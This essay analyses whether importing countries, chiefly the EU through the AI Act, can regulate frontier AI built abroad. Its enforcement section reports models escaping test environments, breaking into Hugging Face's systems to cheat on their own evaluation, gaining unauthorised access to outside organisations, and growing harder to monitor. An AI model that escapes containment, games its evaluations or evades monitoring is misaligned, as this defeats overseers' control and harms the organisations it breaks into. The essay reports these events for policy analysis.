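# Can countries without frontier AI developers regulate frontier AI?

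## How a country's rules can reach a model built abroad

Frontier AI means general-purpose models, able to do many different tasks, at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and nearly all of these companies have their headquarters in the United States or China. People use the models almost everywhere, so most governments face a technology whose developers are subject to another country's laws. Scholars and policy analysts disagree about how much those governments can do to regulate it.

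Training, the long and costly computation in which a model learns from data, determines what the model can do, and every product built on the model inherits those abilities. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the developer's training data and safety tuning, but the images may appear wherever the model is available. The same is true of help with making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. The government of the country where the harm occurs has no inspectors at the training site and cannot license or tax the developer.

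### Which countries are importers

An importing country is one where people use frontier models but no frontier developer has its headquarters. The EU counts as one, although it is a bloc of 27 states. The category's boundary is blurry, but Schwab and colleagues define it by computing power. A country leaves the group once a developer based there has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates still put both below that threshold in July 2026, so France and Canada count as importers. One large training run could give France a frontier developer of its own to govern, but France would have no more power over American developers than before.

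Britain is harder to classify. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. Schwab and colleagues include Britain in their sample of countries without a frontier developer. Alphabet's ownership supports that choice, since the parent company in California has the final say over the models. But British law applies to DeepMind's offices and research staff, which gives Britain more leverage than most countries that import frontier models.

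### Three meanings of "meaningfully regulate"

In the weakest sense, to "meaningfully regulate" frontier AI is to control how people use it within the country, for example by requiring a doctor to check a model's diagnosis. A stronger sense requires the developer to change how it builds or tests the model, for example by running a test for dangerous biological knowledge that it would otherwise have skipped. The strongest sense requires risk to fall worldwide, which may not happen if the developer sells the safer version only in the country that asked for it. Even a government that cares only about its own citizens has reason to want risk to fall worldwide, because an attacker can use a model in one country against a network in another.

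People who seem to disagree about whether these countries can regulate frontier AI often interpret the question differently. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer (2024), in *Global AI Governance*, conclude that "deployer states", their term for countries whose firms adapt and use models built elsewhere, can enforce their own rules. They mean rules for local users of AI, and they concede that enforcement against the big foreign developers is much harder. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, writes flatly that "the EU can't regulate the models". Leicht objects to attempts to steer AI development from abroad, but wants these same governments to work on how AI is deployed at home. The two sides do disagree about joint action. Hacker and colleagues think that countries importing AI can influence developers together, by writing international technical standards in bodies where each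 country usually has one vote. Leicht sees no way that the US government would let other countries dictate what it does on AI.

### Where an importer can take hold

A government's power over a model changes as the model moves from the data centre to the user. During training, an importing country can order almost nothing and has nobody to punish, because the staff, the computers and the company's main assets are all under another government's law. That other government has far greater powers. In June 2026, according to the Washington research institute Brookings, the US government used an export-control directive to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the controls ended. A few importing countries do have leverage during training, because they supply parts of the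 chain that produces advanced chips. Leicht accepts that this leverage is real but thinks using it would be economic suicide.

A foreign developer first needs something from an importing country when it releases a model on that country's market. The country can make tests, documents, safety measures or accident reports a condition of sale, and it can fine the developer itself or shut it out of the market. The EU's AI Act works this way. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on AI models, can demand access to a model, impose fines if the developer refuses, and in extreme cases have the model withdrawn.

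Legally, a rule of this kind governs only the sale. Leicht argues that it in effect governs development too when the market is vital to the developer and a separate product for it is impractical. But few countries are vital markets. A fine also hurts only a company that has assets in the country or wants to keep trading there. Hacker and colleagues count only a handful of states with enough power to enforce their digital rules abroad. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and run, there may be no sale to forbid.

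A country that imports AI models can regulate the local organizations that deploy them. When a bank, a hospital or a software firm uses a model in its work, the government can forbid particular uses, require human checks, require labels on AI-generated content, and fine firms that disobey, all without help from abroad. Hacker and colleagues expect such rules to be easier to enforce than rules for the big online platforms. Many firms of all sizes deploy AI, so the regulator does not face a few very large companies that can outspend it, and firms that bear the cost of complying have a motive to act against rivals that do not comply.

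A country that imports a model cannot get a differently trained one by regulating deployers. A bank can adapt a system or refuse to use it, but it cannot see or change how the developer trained it. Schwab and colleagues point to another gap. Governments tend to attach AI duties to older laws, which require a bank to report a suspicious payment or a data leak, so a model failure that causes neither may go unreported. Rules for deployers also don't cover anyone who opens an account directly with the developer and uses the model to plan a crime.

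A government can set conditions for a foreign developer through a purchasing contract, even if it has no other authority over that developer. A ministry can ask for test results or security guarantees as a term of the deal, and buy from another supplier if the developer refuses. Schwab and colleagues, following Leicht, distinguish conditions on the evidence a supplier must produce, which treat domestic and foreign models alike, from conditions that favour domestic suppliers. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI contains conditions of the first kind. A government's influence through such terms depends on its AI budget, and the terms don't cover private customers, though several governments with the same terms would matter more to a developer than one.

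### The Brussels effect

In *The Brussels Effect*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) set out the best-known theory of how one jurisdiction's rules spread worldwide. She argued that the EU exports its standards without treaties or other countries' cooperation. Foreign companies meet EU rules to keep their European customers, and many then find it simpler to follow the same rules everywhere.

In a later interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, set out five conditions, all of which must hold:

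- **Market size.** The market must be so large that companies cannot afford to stay away.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The state must have institutions able to write good rules and enforce them.
- **Strict rules.** It must want demanding standards, since a company that already meets a tougher rulebook has no reason to change for a laxer one.
- **Consumers who cannot move away.** An investor can shift money to another financial centre. A shopper in Lyon stays in Lyon, and the company has to come to her on French terms.
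- **Products that companies cannot cheaply split by market.** If making two versions costs little, the strict one stays in Europe.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) estimated that the EU makes up at least 15 percent of the world market for AI. The EU's regulatory capacity is less certain. Hacker and colleagues noted in 2024 that the EU planned 46.5 million euros for its AI Office, while Britain had earmarked 116 million for an AI safety institute, which tests models but cannot order changes.

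Most of the argument about AI concerns whether companies will sell one version of a product in the EU and another elsewhere. A company that has decided to stay in the EU has already paid the fixed cost of meeting EU rules, so that cost doesn't affect this choice. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that the company will sell the compliant version everywhere if the sales it loses elsewhere, plus the extra running cost of compliance there, are less than the cost of keeping two versions and meeting other countries' rules separately. Bradford adds that reputation also matters, because some companies do not want customers elsewhere to learn that Europeans get better protection.

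Whether a developer can limit its compliance to one country's market depends on the product. In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), Engler contrasted two cases. LinkedIn's algorithms draw on one worldwide network of users and are hard to divide by country, whereas a developer that builds many hiring models, for different job openings and possibly different regions, can apply EU rules to just the models used in the EU. Schwab and colleagues report Christoph's argument that most AI compliance is easy to split by market, because a provider can keep the trained model identical everywhere and cheaply give European customers the full paperwork and others the minimum. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because safety requirements may eventually force changes to the model itself, though EU rules could then shape practice only if the EU specified them early enough.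 Iradukunda, whom they also cite, holds that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code by which developers can show that they meet the Act's duties, already apply to the model itself, which makes a separate version for each market expensive. Much therefore also depends on the duty, since a developer can confine a report to one market far more easily than it can train a second frontier model.

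The phrase "Brussels effect" also covers two different processes. Companies may voluntarily apply an EU rule worldwide, as many websites did when they began asking all visitors for consent to use their data. Other governments may also copy the rule into their own law. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, cites California's 2018 privacy act and Brazil's 2020 data protection law, both inspired by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. (Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes two further senses: EU laws that apply directly to conduct abroad, and EU standards that enter international agreements.) The difference matters considerably for safety, because a developer that adopts a rule worldwide changes its conduct for everybody, while a government that copies one gains a legal power and then has to find out whether a foreign developer will obey. Crum doubts that the AI Act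 will repeat the success of the privacy rules, partly because the risks of AI are much less certain and partly because the Act leaves much open.

### Staying or leaving: a worked example

A country can influence a foreign developer this way only if the developer stays in its market, which depends heavily on the market's size. In a hypothetical example, a developer earns 300 million a year in a large market and 15 million in a small one, before compliance costs. Each country has its own rulebook, which costs 40 million a year to meet because the tests, engineers and documents required don't get cheaper when there are fewer customers. The developer stays in the large market, where it still earns 260 million after complying, but leaves the small one, where it would lose 25 million, even if the small country's rules are better.

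If the small country accepts the documents that the developer has already written for the large one, the cost falls to 3 million, and the developer keeps 12 million and stays. As a precedent from outside AI, Siegmann and Anderljung mention that New Zealand has written the CE mark, the label showing that a product meets EU requirements, into its own rules and spares products that carry it additional checks. But a country that does this takes on the larger market's decisions, including their gaps, and if the larger market relaxes its rules, there may soon be no documents to accept.

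A developer might also leave a profitable market to deter other regulators. In the example, under the cheaper terms, leaving the small country costs the developer 12 million a year. If that exit persuades just one other government to drop a separate rulebook that would have cost 40 million, the developer comes out 28 million ahead. Leaving the large market would cost 260 million, so the exit would have to prevent seven such rulebooks to pay for itself. The threat to leave is therefore most believable against small countries. It is weaker where a rival would take over the customers, and it fails if other governments decide they can manage without the product.

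### What the dispute turns on

Developers have a financial reason to comply rather than leave when a country's market is large or its rules are cheap to meet. But a company may still leave if it worries that complying would encourage other countries to impose their own rules.

A regulator might not enforce its rules if the developer's home government, in most cases the United States, pressures it not to. The process Bradford described doesn't need any other government's agreement, but the situation is different when one of them actively objects. Leicht expects developers to ask Washington for help as soon as a European rule becomes a real burden.

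A country with a smaller market than the EU's can still regulate its own deployers and set terms for its own purchases. To change what a developer does before release, it would have to adopt a larger market's rules, act jointly with other countries, or offer the developer something that makes complying worthwhile.

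## The case that market access gives real leverage

The EU has the best chance of any importer of changing what foreign developers do, because its market is large and its rules are already law. The European Commission holds that these rules apply to every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory" once the enforcement powers began in August 2026.

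Siegmann and Anderljung gave the case for EU leverage academic support in 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. They forecast that companies would apply parts of it worldwide and that other governments would copy parts of it. They thought the companies most likely to do so were large American technology firms with products that the draft classed as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. But the high-risk rules still do not apply, and the EU's leverage over frontier developers rests instead on rules for general-purpose models, which were not in the Commission's original 2021 proposal.

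Hacker and colleagues argue that countries can enforce rules against their own deployers. Those deployers can also help the EU enforce its rules against developers. A European firm that builds a product on an American model needs to know what the model can and cannot do, and Article 53 of the Act requires the developer to tell it. The firm therefore has a commercial interest in the developer's compliance, and it can report violations to the AI Office through a dedicated channel, which the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

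### Whom the Act covers and what it requires

The European Union's AI Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a model and puts it on the market under their own name, whether for payment or free of charge, so a company can't escape the Act by giving its model away. Developers of openly downloadable models don't have to produce some of the required documents, unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

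The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly above the threshold. The Act's threshold is about a tenth of the one Schwab and colleagues use to define a frontier developer, so it also covers models some way behind the frontier. The European Commission can add models below the threshold because of their abilities or number of users. The Commission says developers must notify it as soon as they know they are developing a model with systemic risk, so their contact with the regulator can begin before release.

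Article 53 requires the developer of any general-purpose model to keep technical documentation on training and testing for the AI Office, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds the duties that matter most for safety. The developer must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, including any that arise during development. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and secure both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

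### The Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that doesn't sign the code must show the Commission in some other way that it meets the same duties.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to the Code, while Meta publicly refused, as TechBriefly reported. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission in an open letter to suspend the Act's main obligations for two years. The Commission declined, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. By 2026 the Commission reported that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code.

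The signatures on the Code are some evidence of leverage, since American developers accepted European oversight of their safety work when they could have refused, as Meta did. But signing placed little burden on them at first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published safety frameworks before the Code existed, and for the first year the Commission had no power to fine anyone for breaking the rules on models. Meta therefore risked no fine during that year either, though the rules still applied to it.

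The delay that companies obtained in 2026 did not cover frontier models. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The AI Office began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as planned. According to EUbusiness, developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before 2 August 2025.

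### What the AI Office can order

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. If these are not enough, the Commission can request documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance under Article 91. It sets a deadline, and it can fine a company that sends incomplete or misleading answers.

If documents don't settle the matter, or if the AI Office suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), evaluators can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts it, including every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show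 what the evaluators did. An AI safety institute that relies on voluntary agreements can't compel a developer to do any of this.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. A developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so a regulator needs to be good at evaluating models to use this power well. In an emergency, if initial evidence points to a breach, the Commission can impose interim measures before it opens a case, such as keeping a model off the market.

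Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover, a developer can't shrink the maximum by selling less in Europe. A hypothetical developer with 30 billion euros in annual sales, 15 percent of them in the EU, could be fined up to 900 million euros, a fifth of its annual EU sales. A fine that size would hurt, but the company would probably lose more by leaving the EU, unless the Commission fined it repeatedly.

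### Enforcement in 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the AI Office its first hard case. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

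The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives the date, which fits Virkkunen's account to the press that week. She told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that only some developers of the most advanced models received requests, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with the others. The AI Office asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

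On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of its AI Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Enforcement had begun before these October requests, which attracted more attention.

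In November, the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents had happened, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked for information about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). That was still the case on 6 December. Both American companies had answered a European regulator's questions about tests they ran before release, which is more than sceptics might have expected.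 But answering questions is the easiest kind of compliance, and the Commission had not yet ordered either company to change a model or pay a fine.

How the EU learned of the OpenAI incident is also uncertain. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents, and Euractiv refers to a notification that OpenAI made under the Act, but this is a press report, not a notice published by either side. If OpenAI did notify the AI Office, the reporting duty gave a foreign regulator information about events inside an American laboratory. The duty added little if the AI Office learned of the break-in from OpenAI's public disclosure.

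### Does the Act cover models under test?

The companies' best defence is that both incidents happened during testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited in the October reports argue that this puts the tests outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, the EU can regulate a model only once it is on the market, even if its developer is already using it internally.

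Article 2 makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act does cover. Hugging Face's production systems were real-world conditions, but the Act defines real-world testing as something a company sets up outside the laboratory to gather data. OpenAI had meant its test to stay in a closed environment, so an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires developers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as its use. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The argument is strongest for a model that was already on sale in Europe. Stan names OpenAI's flagship, Sol, as one of the two models involved, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model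 that the company used only internally.

Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published in Lawfare, that even a model that is never sold may be covered. Guidance from the Commission supports this, since it treats a model as placed on the market when the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer is exempt from this rule only if all three conditions hold: the use is purely internal and not essential to serving customers, nobody's rights are affected, and the model poses no systemic risk. A frontier model would normally fail the last condition, even if the company used it only internally.

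A gap remains because the market has to be the EU's. If a model runs only on American servers for American staff, its connection to Europe is weak, and the developer would surely say so in court. No court can settle the point until the Commission takes a decision and a company challenges it. A win for the Commission would considerably increase the EU's leverage by extending its authority to a stage at which importing countries otherwise have almost none.

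### Too few people to check

Critics also doubt that the AI Office has enough staff. According to Stan, its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. Agence Europe similarly reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The scientific panel and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, help them, and they can hire outside experts for an evaluation. A team of this size can write requests and read the replies, but it would find it much harder to evaluate several companies' newest models in depth while those companies keep releasing more.

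Supporters of the Act share the worry. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check their claims about computing power and test results.

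### Does a European rule change models elsewhere?

Even if developers comply in Europe, people in Brazil or Kenya benefit only if the same measures apply to the models they use. Christoph thinks developers can usually keep one model and vary only the paperwork, while Iradukunda thinks the Code's safety measures act on the model itself. Because the Act's duties differ so much, each is right about some of them.

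| Duty | Can a developer confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Technical documents for the AI Office | Yes. Nobody else has to receive them. |
| Public summary of training content | No. Anyone can read it once it is published. |
| Copyright policy for training data | Only with difficulty, since one training run serves all markets. |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | The report, yes. The developer's knowledge of the results, no. |
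| Reducing systemic risk | A filter on European accounts, yes. A change in training, only by keeping a second model. |
| Security against theft | Hardly. A thief needs only one copy of the model. |
| Incident reports | Yes. |

Security is the clearest case for Iradukunda. A developer that guards its model weights better to satisfy the AI Office protects everyone whom a stolen copy could harm. The benefit of risk reduction outside Europe is less certain because it depends largely on the developer's method. A developer that trains its model to refuse help with biological weapons has little reason to sell a more dangerous version elsewhere, but one that uses a separate program to screen users' requests can easily turn it off outside Europe.

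A measure that a developer applies worldwide shows EU influence only if the developer would not have taken it anyway. A company might test a new model for dangerous biological knowledge partly because of EU rules, California's 2025 law or its own safety framework, and outsiders can rarely tell which.

The Thomson Reuters Foundation looked for signs of wider influence among 2,973 companies and found that 47 percent of those citing the AI Act were based outside the EU. Foreign companies seem to have noticed the law, but this is weak evidence that they behave differently. A company can mention a law in its public documents with little effort, perhaps just to warn investors of a legal risk. Many of those foreign companies may also sell in Europe, where the Act binds them directly, so citing it is no evidence of how they treat customers in other countries. Few companies train frontier models,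 so almost all of the 2,973 must be in other businesses. Better evidence would come from comparing the safeguards on one model inside and outside Europe, before and after a European duty took effect.

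## The case that developers and Washington can defeat foreign rules

The Commission has not yet made OpenAI or Anthropic do anything expensive, and Anton Leicht doubts that it ever will. He wrote before enforcement began, so events since then partly test his view.

### Leicht's argument

Leicht first points out that the rules for entering a vital market in effect govern how AI is developed. Supporters of the Brussels effect arguably want this, so Washington has reason to see such rules as foreign control over how American companies build AI.

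Leicht thinks such rules last when officials build them up quietly. Mid-level civil servants agree on technical provisions, companies set up procedures to meet them, and the law is hard to undo by the time politicians take an interest. Leicht suggests that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) succeeded this way, but thinks each later law meets opposition sooner. The example is debatable, because the GDPR survived heavy lobbying and more than 3,000 amendments tabled by members of the European Parliament. A large market may therefore be able to keep a rule even when it attracts wide attention.

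AI is now too prominent for other countries to regulate quietly. Governments consider it important to their economies and their power, the US administration watches who regulates its technology companies, and European governments fear retaliation. Leicht doubts that a change of party in Washington would help much, since even a Democratic administration would not be eager for Europeans to regulate American AI companies.

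If a provision becomes burdensome, Leicht expects the developer to enlist the administration and use its own economic weight to get around it. The developer doesn't have to leave Europe for this to work. Developers have signed the Code of Practice and answered the AI Office's questions, but that doesn't refute the prediction, which concerns only burdensome rules.

Leicht objects to the EU spending scarce influence on frontier-model rules that Washington can block, not to the quality of the rules. Leicht also argues that the attempt makes safety policy look like a European import to American voters, but concedes that the AI Act's general weaknesses affect these rules least and calls the Code's safety and security chapter "a very effective implementation tool".

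Leicht wants importing countries to prepare for AI they cannot control. They would fund defences against criminals and terrorists who misuse models, and develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones spread. They would also plan for the economic damage if income moves from their workers to American AI companies, which they would struggle to tax. A country can do much of this without a developer's cooperation. But better defences don't make the model safer, and a small country may find them more expensive than a test the developer could have run once for everybody.

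### Have companies withheld their products?

A company can also put pressure on a regulator by keeping a product off the market. The best-known European cases involve several different laws.

| Product | Announced | Company's reason | Law at issue | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | July 2024 | Unpredictable regulators | GDPR (privacy) | Licences excluded EU companies but not end users |
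| Apple Intelligence on iPhones and iPads | June 2024 | Risks to privacy and security from opening the system to rivals | Digital Markets Act (competition) | Arrived in spring 2025 |
| Meta's Llama 4 | April 2025 | Uncertainty about the AI Act | AI Act, according to Meta | Same restriction as on earlier models |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | June 2026 | Rival assistants would get access to private data | Digital Markets Act (competition) | No launch date as of 1 July 2026 |
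| OpenEvidence, a medical AI service | 2026 | Regulatory risk | Not specified | Left the EU and Britain |

Meta planned not to offer the EU its future multimodal models, which handle images, audio and video as well as text. According to Axios' *Meta won't offer future multimodal AI models in EU* (2024), the company's problem was how to train on Europeans' data under the GDPR. Regulators had made it pause plans to use public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta still intended to launch in Britain, which has a nearly identical privacy law, so how regulators applied the law seems to have mattered more than its text.

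The ban was also narrower than it sounded. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU may build a product on these models and sell it to Europeans, but a company based in the EU may not use the models. Meta's decision therefore harmed European software firms more than European consumers.

Meta's restriction on Llama 4 is the only one that a large developer has blamed on the AI Act, The Decoder reports. The Act's duties on models would not take effect for another four months, and Meta had imposed the same restriction before because of privacy law, so the Act was probably one reason at most.

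Apple's disputes concern the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024) reported the first delay. Apple soon brought the features to Macs in Europe, and Fortune (2024) explained that the law's access duties don't cover Macs. In October 2024, Apple said the features would reach European iPhones and iPads the following April, according to Silicon Republic's *Apple Intelligence is coming to the EU in April 2025* (2024). They arrived at about that time. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence Is Coming to the E.U. In April* points out that Apple planned to add French, German, Italian and Spanish that same April, so many Europeans would have had to wait until then anyway to use the features in their own language.

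The dispute over Siri AI, a new version of Apple's assistant, has been harder to settle. Apple says in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that it offered to build an intermediary through which rival assistants could safely reach the same functions, and to introduce it over 18 months. Chan (2026), in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, reports that a Commission spokesman told the Associated Press that Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption and that the law did not prevent a launch. The EU's Henna Virkkunen and Apple's Tim Cook held talks on 30 June, but Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, described the product as still blocked the next day, so withholding a popular product had not made the Commission give way.

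OpenEvidence is the only company in the table that left completely. Two lawyers mention its departure in an opinion piece for the FII Institute, but they don't say which law caused it. The AI Act cannot explain why the company also left Britain, where the Act doesn't apply.

The broadest evidence on frontier developers is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research centre GovAI. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain, relative to the United States. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law, and find no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of them.

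But the Act's duties on models applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The study therefore can't show how a developer would respond to a large fine or an order to change a model.

Most of the delays matter less than a company leaving Europe would. By the study's ranking, Europeans had to wait for the world's best model only once, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late in 2024. Even then, developers in Europe could build applications on it from the start. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies brought every publicly released model to Europe on time.

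Threats to leave are also easy to make. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company would "cease operating" if it could not comply with the draft AI Act, as DW recalled a year later. OpenAI stayed and signed the Code. An empty threat can still lead legislators to soften a draft, but leaving a market as large as the EU would usually cost a developer far more than complying.

Britain has less to bargain with. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) say that companies may leave Britain rather than comply with unusual rules, and that it lacks both the EU's power to shape markets and America's direct influence over the industry. They still recommend a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development, so they evidently think some rules are mild or familiar enough for companies to accept. GovAI's figures can't show whether companies would leave, because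 Britain has not yet imposed a demanding rule on frontier models.

### The survey behind the "60 percent" figure

Critics of European regulation often cite a survey in which nearly 60 percent of EU and British developers reported launch delays. The FII Institute's article uses the figure to argue against the AI Act. Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* attributes the figure to a trade group, The App Association (ACT). Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of the group's funding. Apple has been fighting EU digital rules in its own interest.

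*EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025), by the polling firm TechnoMetrica, reports a survey of 557 owners and senior managers of technology firms with up to 250 employees, conducted in late August and early September 2025. About half of the firms develop AI. Of those developers, 59 percent said that regulation had delayed product development, 14 percent "significantly" and 45 percent "somewhat".

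The question was about regulation in general, and respondents mentioned approval processes and privacy rules among other causes. The figure in a comparable American survey was 44 percent, according to Semafor, so much of the delay would probably exist without the AI Act. Of the same European firms, 61 percent expected regulation to speed up the use of AI by creating clarity and trust. The survey does suggest that rules burden small firms, and 35 percent of developers said they had removed or weakened features to comply with EU law. But the survey is not evidence of whether OpenAI or Google would leave Europe.

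### Opposition from the US government

Washington has repeatedly threatened countries over their digital rules, but has rarely aimed at rules for frontier models. At the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments increasing pressure on its technology companies. He criticised the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which covers online content. On the same day, the European Commission announced it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for AI harms, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Officials must have prepared that decision before Vance spoke, though they may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the new administration. The AI Act's rules on models did not change.

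Ten days later President Trump signed a memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines and Penalties*. In it he told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations. Such threats can work. Canada dropped its digital services tax that June after Trump broke off trade talks. But that was a tax, and the memorandum produced no visible change in any rule on frontier models.

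The administration challenged the frontier rules more directly in April 2025, when the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice, Bloomberg reported. The Commission still published the Code in July with its safety chapter included, though Washington may have influenced details of the text. The legal duties behind the Code took effect on schedule in August.

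On 25 August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept digital taxes or rules on digital services and markets. In December, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral among the possible targets. The AI Office still received its enforcement powers on schedule in August 2026. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems, but European companies had also asked for a delay, so US pressure doesn't fully explain the postponement.

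Leicht's main prediction therefore remains largely untested. A fine or an order to withdraw a model would give a developer a much stronger reason to ask for help than a request for information does. Fear of retaliation may also have kept countries from proposing some rules or opening some investigations, which would leave no public record.

The midterm elections of November 2026 improved the EU's prospects somewhat. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU has since renewed its push for a global agreement on AI. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees an opening to discuss AI with Congress, and Virkkunen is raising it in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. But Trump still controls trade policy and the agencies that would respond to a European fine, and the elections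 did not change any rules on frontier models.

### The export-control order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government cut off access to two frontier models worldwide, and no foreign rule was involved. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and had given Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On the evening of 12 June it received a letter ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not tell who was a foreign national, so it switched both models off for everyone, as *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reports.

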